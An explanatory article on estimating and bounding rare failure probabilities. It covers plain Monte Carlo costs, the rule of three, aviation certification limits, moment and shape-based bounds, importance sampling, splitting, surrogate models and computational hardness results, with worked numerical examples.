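# Limiting the permitted input distributions to make rare-failure probabilities computable

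## Why is the probability of a rare failure expensive to compute?

Engineers and regulators often need to know how likely a system is to fail without knowing exactly what conditions it will meet. They usually use a risk model, which is a function or computer simulation G that takes inputs X and returns an outcome that either counts as failure or does not. The input distribution P gives the probabilities of the possible inputs. The failure probability, P[G(X) fails], is the chance under P that the risk model returns a failure. In much engineering work, G returns a number, such as a stress or a temperature, and failure means that the number reaches a threshold a. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) uses "certification" to mean showing that P[G(X) ≥ a] is no larger than a small tolerance ε.

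One example is a building in a storm. The inputs are the speed and direction of the wind, the weight on the floors and the strength of the steel. G is a structural simulation that calculates the stress in every beam, and the building fails if the stress in any beam exceeds that beam's strength. P describes how often winds of each speed blow at the site and how much the strength of steel varies from batch to batch.

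Software is a less obvious case because it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect. Chance enters only through the inputs it receives from its environment, some of which trigger a hidden fault. A digital flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second or more. If each input has the same independent chance p of producing an error, the chance of at least one error in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second has 360,000 inputs, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for the whole flight requires p to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

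### The cost of plain sampling

The direct way to estimate a failure probability p is plain sampling, also known as crude Monte Carlo: draw N inputs at random from P, run the model on each, and divide the number of failures by N. Each run amounts to the toss of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability p. The estimate therefore has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. Its standard error, as a fraction of p itself, is √((1 − p)/(pN)), which for small p is very nearly 1/√(pN). Setting this equal to a target d and solving for N gives

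N ≈ 1/(p d²).

The error has to be relative to p, because an estimate of "zero, give or take one in a thousand" can't distinguish a p of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁵. The formula implies that the expected number of failures in the sample, pN, must equal 1/d², so a 10% standard error takes about a hundred observed failures, whatever the value of p. When p is smaller, it takes more runs to observe that many.

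For p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10%, N is 10⁸. At one hour a run, a single computer would need about 11,400 years, and ten thousand computers would need a little over a year. If each run took a millisecond, one computer would need only 28 hours. The long computing time comes from the combination of a rare failure and a slow model. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or the complexity of G, which is the main advantage of plain sampling and the reason analysts use it wherever it is feasible.

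A 10% standard error is also a fairly modest aim. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a number of runs sufficient to keep the chance of a large relative error below a chosen level. For at most a 5% chance of missing p by more than 10%, the formula gives about 2,000/p runs, or two billion when p is 10⁻⁶. (The usual bell-curve approximation would give about 384/p.) One of the paper's examples is a collision-avoidance system, where the input is sensor data from a collision scenario and failure is an impact above some speed. For the class of models studied, with inputs that follow a bell curve, p shrinks exponentially as the threshold for failure rises. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so safer designs take more runs to evaluate. With a single such input, a threshold three standard deviations above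 the mean takes about 74,000 runs for a 10% standard error, and a threshold at six takes about 100 billion.

### What a clean record is worth

Often the sample contains no failures. The estimate of p and its calculated standard error are then both zero, and the zero standard error is wrong. We can instead calculate how large p could be without making the absence of failures surprising. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If p were larger than this, n runs would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

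Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report series of operations without a complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. It asks for fewer runs than a proper estimate does, but the number still grows as 1/p:

| Failure probability | Runs for a 10% standard error | Time at one hour a run | Failure-free runs for a 95% upper limit at that value | Time at one hour a run |
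|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 11 years | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 11,400 years | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 11.4 million years | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The table makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. A system whose true failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁶ has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. Even a system ten times safer will fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs a failure probability far below the claimed bound.

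The 95% limit can also be far above what anyone believes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit a standard example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of 0.15% with the old agent. They then suppose that a doctor expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. Updating that belief on the same 167 patients gives a 95% upper value of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. The whole improvement comes from what the doctor assumed. Even with assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral, the upper value ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which one the analyst picks.

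A high estimate is also not always cautious, because overestimating one probability can lead to underestimating another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came to 1.8% using the rule-of-three upper limit as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average rate implied by the medical evidence. The upper limit on the false-positive rate therefore led to an underestimate of her chance of having the disorder, which was the probability that mattered to her parents.

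### How small the required probabilities are

Permitted failure probabilities vary widely between fields. Owhadi and colleagues list a tolerance of 0.05 for the collapse of soil embankments in surface mining and 10⁻⁶ for the added lifetime risk of cancer from a substance under US environmental law. They also cite a formula for structures, 10⁻⁴ × K × (design life in years)/(number of people at risk), where K is 0.5 for bridges and 0.005 for places of public safety such as dams. A bridge with a design life of 100 years and 50 people at risk may have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴.

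The best-known limit on the probability of a rare failure comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current guidance for makers of transport airplanes. It defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would normally destroy the airplane and kill several people. Such a condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. For a hazardous condition, which is less severe, the limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷.

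The 10⁻⁹ figure rests on rougher assumptions than its precision suggests. In the 1960s the British authority responsible for certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It attributed roughly a tenth of them to the design of aircraft systems, which gave a total allowance of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for such causes. It then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the airplane as a whole, though summaries of the rule often leave this unclear. The FAA adds that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

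Testing cannot directly confirm such a low failure probability. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, observing one failure by testing a single copy would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allow, would take 114,000 years, and testing ten thousand would still take 114 years. They also examine models that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six stages of repair. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* says that developers of software for the most critical roles do not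 usually supply a rigorous demonstration that it meets its numerical requirement.

Manufacturers reach 10⁻⁹ by analysis instead. They estimate the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to measure, and combine them. If either of two channels alone can keep an airplane under control, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, provided the failures are independent. The low result depends almost entirely on this independence assumption, which restricts the input distribution. If one lightning strike in ten million flight hours disabled both channels, the true probability would be about a thousand times higher.

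### A slow model and an unknown distribution

Even if runs take little computing time, the analyst may not know P. Suppose an engineer replaces the slow simulation of the building with a formula that takes a microsecond. She can run it a billion times in under twenty minutes and obtain a very precise failure probability, but only for the distribution of winds she typed in. If the site has 50 years of weather records and some extreme gust appears in none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on the yearly chance of that gust, and more computing will not lower that limit. When a test instead draws its inputs at random from a list the tester wrote, the tester knows P exactly and the only obstacle is the number of runs.

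Engineers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the inputs themselves, such as the wind from one year to the next. Epistemic uncertainty is the analyst's lack of knowledge about that variation or about the model. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, so the distinction depends partly on the modeller's situation. The two kinds can also occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building, which varies by chance. Engineers learn the wind's statistics from historical data, so their description of the variation also has epistemic uncertainty.

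The risk model can also be wrong. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate their method with a steel ball fired at a steel plate. Their formula for the size of the hole contains seven constants, which they fitted to 56 experimental data points. They write that in practical applications neither G nor P is known in advance. An analyst has at most a collection of models and distributions that physical laws, data and expert judgement have not ruled out.

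Reducing the number of test runs needed doesn't remove the uncertainty about the distribution of operating conditions. The assurance company DNV, in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, describes a way of testing drones and driver-assistance systems that aims most of the runs at likely failures, then corrects for that selection. For the same number of runs, it gives tighter upper limits on the failure probability than plain sampling. DNV adds that the limits hold only if the simulator or test set-up reflects the real system well enough and the assumed distribution is appropriate.

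### Computing within a limit

One way to address both difficulties is to permit only some inputs, such as wind speeds up to a stated maximum, or only some distributions, such as those with a stated average or with independent inputs. The analyst then computes the failure probability within that limit or, if the limit allows many distributions, the largest failure probability that any of them gives. If the true distribution is among them, the true failure probability cannot be higher, and the analyst doesn't need to know which distribution is the true one. A limit can also reduce the number of runs needed, since the analyst may be able to use it to work out where failures lie or which cases to skip.

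How useful the result is depends on the basis for the limit. The analyst may know that the limit holds, as when a manufacturer measures the thickness of every plate before shipping. She may only assume it, as when she treats two control channels as independent. The FAA warns that such independence may not exist in practice, and asks for specific studies of whether, for example, equipment could damage other equipment in the same part of the airplane. Someone may also enforce the limit on the system, for example by adding a filter that rejects sensor readings outside a set range.

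Aviation already uses limits like this. When manufacturers assess single failures, the FAA does not require them to assume that the failure happens outside the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and other conditions in which the airplane ordinarily flies. Pilots and automatic protections partly enforce this limit by keeping nearly all flights inside the envelope. For the remaining flights, the limit is an assumption, and the calculation does not cover them.

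## In what ways can the permissible inputs be limited, and what does each way buy?

Let A be the permissible class, the set of input distributions that the analyst allows to be the true one. The upper bound for A is

U(A) = sup { P[G(X) fails] : P in A },

where "sup" means the largest value, or the value that the probabilities approach if no single distribution reaches it. Without any limit, A includes a distribution that puts all its probability on an input that fails, so U(A) is 1 for any system that can fail at all. A limit removes distributions from A. Limits differ in how far they bring U(A) down and in the kind of computation they make possible.

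A single input, X, is enough to compare most of these limits. Suppose X has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, G returns X, and failure means a value of 5 or more. X could be the load on a beam, measured in standard deviations from its average.

### Range, averages and independence

A bounded support is a set S of inputs such that every permitted distribution gives zero probability to anything outside S. The analyst can then search S for an input that fails, without using probabilities. If X must lie between −4 and 4, no input fails and the failure probability is zero. If X may lie between −10 and 10, some inputs fail and U(A) is still 1. Engineers use this kind of worst-case search to check a structure against the most damaging earthquake of a given magnitude. Owhadi and Scovel (2018), in *Towards Machine Wald*, repeat a common complaint that this search ignores how unlikely several unrelated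 inputs are to take bad values together.

Moment constraints fix averages such as the mean and the variance, or confine them to a range. The Russian mathematician Chebyshev asked how much a particular segment of a metal rod of uneven density can weigh, given the rod's length, weight, centre of gravity and moment of inertia. In this version of the problem, weight stands for probability, the centre of gravity for the mean, and the moment of inertia for the variance.

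Fixing only the mean of X gives no useful bound on the failure probability, which is the probability that X is 5 or more. A distribution with 99% of its probability at 5 and 1% at −495 has mean 0, and more extreme versions bring the failure probability arbitrarily close to 1. If X must also stay between −10 and 10, the worst case is 5 with probability 2/3 and −10 with probability 1/3. Fixing the mean and standard deviation gives a much tighter bound. The quantity ((1 + 5X)/26)² is never negative and is at least 1 whenever X is 5 or more, so its average is at least the failure probability. That average is (1 + 10E[X] + 25E[X²])/676, where E denotes an average. With mean 0 and variance 1, it equals 26/676 = 1/26, so the failure probability is at most about 3.8%.

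If X has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that X reaches a threshold v > 0 by 1/(1 + v²). If failure means reaching 5, the bound is 1/26. No smaller bound holds for every such distribution, because an X that equals 5 with probability 1/26 and −0.2 with probability 25/26 has the required mean and standard deviation and fails exactly 1/26 of the time. Both values lie between −10 and 10, so also requiring X to stay in that range doesn't lower the bound.

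*Constructive approaches to concentration inequalities with independent random variables* (2024) describes how semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation with efficient standard software, can give tight bounds from moment constraints and often recover the worst-case distribution too. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (Jin and Sun, 2025) divides each input's range into intervals and fixes the probability and averages within each. A little information about the region near failure can then tighten the bound more than a lot of information about ordinary conditions. Suppose the analyst learns that X is 3 or more with probability 0.5%, and that its average in those cases is 3.5. At most a quarter of those cases can reach 5, with the rest at exactly 3, so the bound drops from 3.8% to 0.125%.

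An analyst may have only a sample rather than exact moments. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (del Castillo and Puig, 2025) covers this case for a non-negative quantity with a finite but unknown mean. If M is the largest of n independent observations, the estimated upper bound on the chance of exceeding a higher level v is M/(nv). With 1,000 observations and a largest value of 4, that is 0.08% for v = 5. The bound is not guaranteed, since at v = M it holds for only about 63% of samples. Tripling the bound raises that share to 95% and the estimate in the example to 0.24%. Extending the bound beyond M also requires v × P(X > v) to keep falling as v rises, so the method still restricts the tail, although the paper describes it as model-free.

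Independence requires the joint distribution of several inputs to be the product of their separate distributions. Suppose X is the sum of 100 inputs, each with mean 0 and each between −0.1 and 0.1, with no requirement on the standard deviation. If the inputs may depend on each other, they can all equal 0.05 with probability 2/3 and all equal −0.1 otherwise, so X can reach 5 with probability 2/3. If they are independent, McDiarmid's inequality limits that probability to at most exp(−2 × 5²/(100 × 0.2²)) = exp(−12.5), or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, where 0.2 is the most that any one input can change X. This bound requires no assumption about the shape of the individual distributions.

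Independence allows calculations that treat the inputs one at a time, but it makes the exact bound harder to find. The standard optimisation methods for moment constraints require that any mixture of permitted distributions also be permitted, and a mixture of two distributions with independent inputs usually does not have independent inputs. For example, if two inputs are both low under one distribution and both high under the other, then under a half-and-half mixture, knowing one input reveals whether the other is low or high. For independent inputs, *Constructive approaches to concentration inequalities with independent random variables* therefore solves an easier problem whose answer is at least as high as the exact bound.

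### Shape

Most measured quantities look nothing like Cantelli's worst case, which has a lump of probability exactly at the threshold. Shape conditions exclude that case, and the simplest is symmetry about the mean. If X has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of X²/25 is 1/25. X²/25 is at least 1 whenever X is 5 or more in either direction, so the two tails together hold at most 4%. Symmetry makes the tails equal, so each holds at most 2%.

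Another condition is a single peak, meaning that the probability density rises up to some point and falls after it. Gauss published a bound for such distributions in 1823, three decades before the version without the peak appeared, as Klaassen notes in *A Markovian Gauß Inequality for Asymmetric Deviations from the Mode* (2023). If the peak is at 0 and the average of X² is 1, then for v above about 1.15

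P(|X| ≥ v) ≤ 4/(9v²).

The proof is easiest to follow for symmetric distributions. Any symmetric distribution with a single peak at 0 is a mixture of flat distributions centred on 0, possibly with some probability at exactly 0. A flat distribution from −c to c has an average X² of c²/3, and |X| exceeds v with probability 1 − v/c. If X follows this flat distribution with probability q and is otherwise 0, the average of X² is 1 only if q = 3/c². The probability that |X| exceeds v is then (3/c²)(1 − v/c), which reaches its maximum of 4/(9v²) at c = 3v/2. Mixing flat distributions of several widths can't raise this maximum.

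For v = 5, the worst distribution gives exactly 0 with probability 94.7% and is otherwise flat between −7.5 and 7.5. The two tails together hold 1.78% of the probability, so the upper tail holds 0.89%. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, show that assuming a single peak but not symmetry gives 4/9 of Cantelli's figure, or 1.7%. They wanted such bounds for manufacturing quality control, to determine how many items could fall outside the specified limits, and they regard a single peak as a natural assumption there.

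A parametric family is much narrower. It contains only distributions with a given formula, P_θ, where θ is a few adjustable numbers, and the analyst finds the upper bound by searching over θ. If X is normal (the bell curve) with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.1, the failure probability is highest at a standard deviation of 1.1, where it is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Changing the family has a larger effect than changing the standard deviation within this range. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the failure probability is zero for a flat distribution, 0.04% for a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) and 0.16% for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. All of these distributions are symmetric and have no second peak.

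The analyst can choose a reference distribution P₀ and permit every distribution within some distance r of it, instead of fixing a formula. She computes the failure probability under P₀ and adds an allowance for the distance. If the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event, the allowance is r. Other measures give quite different allowances.

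The narrowest class contains one fully specified distribution. U(A) is then the failure probability under that distribution, which the analyst can calculate from a formula or estimate by sampling. For a standard normal distribution, the probability of exceeding v is roughly e^(−v²/2)/(v√(2π)) when v is large. At v = 5, this approximation gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, and the exact value is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives that exact value as the customary threshold for announcing a discovery in particle physics.

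| Permitted distributions of X | Upper bound on P(X ≥ 5) |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 3.8% |
| The same, and symmetric | 2.0% |
| The same mean and standard deviation, with a single peak | 1.7% |
| The same, symmetric and with a single peak | 0.89% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.000029% |

Knowing the mean and standard deviation lowers the bound by a factor of 26. Assumptions about shape lower it by a further factor of about 134,000. Symmetry and a single peak account for a factor of 4.3, and assuming a normal distribution accounts for the remaining factor of 31,000. The normal probability drops further below the Cantelli and Gauss bounds as v grows, because it falls roughly as e^(−v²/2) while the bounds fall roughly as 1/v².

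Financial firms have run into this gap. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs explained a fund's losses by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd, Cotter and colleagues calculate in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2008) that one such day should occur about every 10¹³⁵ years under a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality would allow one in every 626 trading days, or about two and a half years. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) discusses a similar claim by partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after what they called a 10-standard-deviation event. The probability of such an event is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ under a normal distribution, but 1 in 203 under a Student's t distribution of the same scale with a much heavier tail. Someone who had given the heavy-tailed distribution only one chance in ten billion of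 being right should favour it by about 65 billion to one after such a loss. The loss is therefore much better evidence that the normal assumption was wrong than that the fund was unlucky.

### Why an added restriction never raises the bound

The bounds in the table fall as the class gets narrower, and under every risk model, narrowing the class can't raise the bound. If class A lies inside class B, every distribution in A is also in B, so its failure probability is at most U(B). The largest failure probability over A, U(A), is therefore also at most U(B).

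Jin and Sun describe this property as a benefit of information, saying that the more an analyst knows, the closer the bounds come to the true failure probability. They add that the true distribution must belong to the class, but the proof doesn't use that condition. Any added restriction lowers the reported worst case or leaves it unchanged, even if the restriction is false.

Suppose that X follows the Student's t distribution above, with a failure probability of 0.16%, and that the regulator tolerates 0.01%. An analyst who assumes only symmetry and a single peak reports a failure probability of at most 0.89%, which is correct but too high to show that the system is safe. Her colleague assumes a normal distribution, reports 0.000029%, and approves a system that fails sixteen times as often as the regulator allows. Nothing in his calculation would reveal the mistake. A bound based on a false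 restriction may still happen to be above the true value, but this is no longer guaranteed.

### Knowledge and convenience

The analyst's reason for each limit therefore matters a great deal. In the steel-ball experiment, Owhadi and colleagues permit plates between 1.524 and 2.667 mm thick and impact angles up to 30 degrees from the perpendicular, both of which an experimenter can measure. They also assume that thickness, angle and speed are independent, which is reasonable if whoever chooses the plate has no influence on the gun.

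An analyst may also have a physical reason to trust a complete formula. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) argues that very small probabilities can be meaningful in particle physics because physicists often have grounds for believing that event counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a steady rate. The paper is responding to statisticians' doubts that probability distributions describe reality accurately as far out as five standard deviations. It says the argument doesn't extend to systematic errors, such as a miscalibrated detector, where physicists partly rely on judgement even for the size of the error.

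Other limits exist because the method needs them. Jin and Sun say that their construction and computational framework require independent inputs, and that dependent inputs would need a different formulation. One of their examples is a roof truss. In an actual roof, members made from the same batch of steel may well be strong or weak together, and the method's need for independence is not evidence that they vary independently. An assumption of independence can be well supported in one application and a guess in another.

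Some simplifications are safe, however. If the exact class is too hard to search, the analyst can replace it with a larger one that is easier to search, for instance by dropping symmetry and keeping only the mean and standard deviation. By the same inequality, U for the larger class is at least as high as U for the exact class, so it is still a valid bound if the original limits were true. But a higher bound may lead her to reject a system that is actually safe.

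## How many model runs does a fully specified distribution save, and when does it fail to help?

An analyst who permits only one distribution doesn't have to search for a worst case, but she still has to estimate the failure probability p under that distribution. Plain sampling requires only a way to draw inputs, but it takes about 100/p runs to estimate p with a 10% relative standard error. A fully specified distribution also has a known density, which gives the relative likelihood of any two inputs. The analyst can therefore draw inputs from another distribution that makes failure common, and use the density to correct for the change.

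### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the density of the input distribution and q(x) the density of the distribution that the analyst actually samples from. Write 1_F(x) for a function that equals 1 if input x fails and 0 otherwise. Then

p = ∫ 1_F(x) f(x) dx = ∫ 1_F(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx,

as long as q is positive at every failing input where f is positive. The right-hand side is an average over draws from q in which each failure counts with weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x). The analyst draws N inputs from q, runs the model on each, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N. If q makes an input a thousand times more likely than f does, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any such q, and the choice of q affects only how much it varies.

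Take the earlier example of a standard normal input X, where failure means a value of 5 or more and p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The analyst samples from a normal distribution centred at 5 with the same standard deviation. The weight is

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

About half the draws now fail. A draw at 5 has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a draw at 6 has 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The average squared weight, counting non-failures as zero, is e²⁵ × P(X ≥ 10), or 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p² and subtracting 1 gives 5.7, the variance of a single run relative to p². A 10% standard error therefore takes about 570 runs, compared with about 3.5 × 10⁸ by plain sampling. At one hour a run, that is 24 days instead of 40,000 years.

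The same calculation for other centres shows that making failures common is not enough:

| Centre of the sampling distribution | Share of draws that fail | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 46,000 |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 120 million |

Under the original distribution, more than 99% of failures lie between 5 and 6. A sampling distribution centred at 10 produces a value below 6 only about once in 32,000 draws, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few draws with very large weights.

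The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, studies the same problem for neural networks. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes the best sampling distribution as roughly one that raises the probability of all failing inputs uniformly. If that distribution drew only failing inputs, every weight would equal p and a single run would give the exact answer. But the analyst would already have to know p and which inputs make the model fail to construct it.

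If she overlooks one of those places, the results may not show it. Suppose the system above also fails when X is −4.5 or less, which raises the true failure probability to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A sampling distribution centred at 5 produces such a value about once in 10²¹ draws. After 570 runs the analyst will almost certainly report about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of about 10%, although the true probability is 13 times higher. The estimate is still right on average, but only because those extremely rare draws would each have a weight of more than 10¹⁵. If she knew about both regions, she could take half her draws around each, and about 940 runs would be enough.

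Bai and colleagues automate the search for such regions when the inputs are normal and a neural network or random forest defines failure. Their algorithm finds the failing input with the highest density, excludes the half of the input space that this point already covers, and searches the rest for another. It then samples from a mixture of distributions centred on all the points found. Each search solves an optimisation problem built from the network's formula, so the analyst needs that formula as well as the ability to run the model.

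### Splitting

Splitting, which engineers often call subset simulation, doesn't require a good guess at q. It breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. For a standard normal X, the chance of reaching 1.28 is 0.1, and given that X reaches 1.28, the chance that it also reaches 2.33 is again 0.1. Continuing through 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26 to 4.75 gives

P(X ≥ 4.75) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

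In a real problem the analyst doesn't know the intermediate thresholds, so she finds them as she goes:

1. She draws 1,000 inputs from the input distribution, runs the model on each, and sets the first threshold at the level that the 100 highest outputs reach.
2. She makes a small random change to each of those 100 inputs. If the new input has a lower density than the old one, she accepts it only with probability equal to the ratio of the two densities. She also rejects it if its output falls below the threshold. After a rejection, she counts the old input again.
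3. She repeats these changes until she has 1,000 inputs, which approximately follow the input distribution restricted to outputs above the threshold. The level that the top 100 of them reach becomes the next threshold.
4. When a threshold would reach the failure level, she stops and multiplies the factors together. The last factor is the share of the current inputs that fail.

A share of 0.1 estimated from M independent inputs has a relative variance of 9/M, and these variances add up to about 54/M over six rounds. A 10% standard error therefore requires 5,400 inputs per round, or a total of about 32,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The actual number of runs needed is higher because inputs produced by small changes resemble one another.

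Splitting uses only ratios of densities, so it works even if the analyst knows the density only up to a constant factor. It requires an output that rises as inputs get closer to failure, and a model that returns only "pass" or "fail" has no intermediate thresholds. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that a version of splitting used on image classifiers still has to search for failing inputs.

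Splitting can also miss a failure region surrounded by inputs that produce ordinary outputs. Suppose the system with a threshold of 4.75 also fails when X is between −3.01 and −3, perhaps because a part resonates at that load. The true failure probability is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The first 1,000 draws miss this band 96% of the time. Every later round starts from inputs above 1.28 and moves in small steps, so it won't find the band either. The analyst then reports about 10⁻⁶, which is 45 times too low.

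### Substitute models

An analyst can also replace the slow model with a fast approximation, often called a surrogate, like the engineer's quick formula for the building. The analyst runs the slow model a few hundred times, fits a formula or neural network to the results, and uses plain sampling on the surrogate. At one hour a run, 300 training runs take less than two weeks, and sampling with the surrogate adds little time. Bai and colleagues mention hospital queues with several classes of patient and complicated priority rules. An analyst can train a neural network on simulated cases to recognise the conditions that lead to congestion, then estimate how often those conditions occur.

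To use the substitute, the analyst needs an input distribution she can sample quickly and training runs on inputs that are likely to cause failure. If p is 10⁻⁶ and she draws the 300 training inputs by plain sampling, there is a 99.97% chance that none of them fails. A substitute trained on pass-or-fail results would then predict "pass" for every input. A substitute trained on numerical outputs can extrapolate towards failure, but small errors greatly change the estimated probability. For a standard normal input, placing the failure threshold at 5.2 instead of 5 reduces the estimate by nearly two-thirds. Evaluating the substitute more times reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the misplaced threshold.

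It is safer to use the substitute to choose the sampling distribution for importance sampling, and then run the original model on every draw. The importance weights correct for the substitute's errors in regions the draws reach, but not in a region the substitute leaves out, because few or no draws will land there.

### A simple distribution with a difficult model

All three methods need some information about where the model fails, which the input distribution doesn't supply. This is clearest with the simplest distribution, n fair coin tosses written as bits. Let the risk model be a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs 1 for failure. The analyst knows the distribution exactly and can read every gate. The failure probability is the number of failing inputs divided by 2ⁿ.

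Computing this number exactly is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that involve counting solutions when a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. No one has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A good relative approximation of the failure probability is also hard to compute, though it would satisfy most engineers. Deciding whether a circuit has any failing input is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. With 100 input bits, a circuit with a single failing input has a failure probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a circuit with none has a failure probability of zero. A method that is always right to within a factor of a thousand must return a positive number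 for the first circuit and zero for the second, so it would solve satisfiability. Plain sampling easily achieves a small absolute error for any circuit, but that is useless when failures are rare.

These results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every circuit, unless satisfiability can be solved quickly. Satisfiability solvers still handle many very large circuits from real chip designs, and they may handle an analyst's circuit too.

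Approximating a complicated distribution with one that is easier to compute with does not avoid the difficulty in general, because the approximation can itself be hard to find. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that it is NP-hard in general to find an approximation that quickly gives any marginal (the probability that some chosen variables take given values), even if the approximation may misjudge the probability of an event by up to a quarter.

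Their proof takes any formula φ in the variables X₁ to Xₙ and adds a variable, Y. The distribution gives equal probability to every assignment in which either Y is true and φ holds, or Y is false and all the Xs are true. If no assignment satisfies φ, Y is never true. If m assignments satisfy φ, Y is true with probability m/(m + 1), which is at least a half. An approximation with an error below a quarter would therefore put the probability of Y above a quarter if φ is satisfiable and below a quarter if it isn't, so computing that one marginal from the approximation would solve satisfiability. Leland and Choi also show that an approximation can be close to the original distribution in this sense and still get particular marginals wrong by an arbitrarily large factor, so it might give a poor estimate of the probability of a rare failure.

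### A model that lists its own failures

Some risk models avoid this difficulty because they are formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of terms joined by OR, where each term requires certain bits to have certain values. Safety engineers produce such formulas when they list the combinations of broken parts that would bring a system down. Checking whether a failing input exists is easy, because any term that doesn't contradict itself provides one. Counting the failing inputs exactly is still #P-complete because the terms overlap, but Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a fast way to approximate the count.

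A term that fixes k bits holds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Let S be the sum of these probabilities over all m terms. S usually exceeds p, because an input that satisfies three terms is counted three times. The Karp–Luby method estimates the ratio p/S from random trials. Each trial picks a term with probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, sets its bits as the term requires, and sets the rest by fair coin tosses. The trial succeeds if no earlier term in the list also holds for the resulting input. Every pairing of a term with an input that satisfies it is equally likely, and each failing input produces a success in exactly one pairing, the one with the first term it satisfies. The chance of success is therefore p/S, and multiplying the observed share of successes by S gives an estimate of p.

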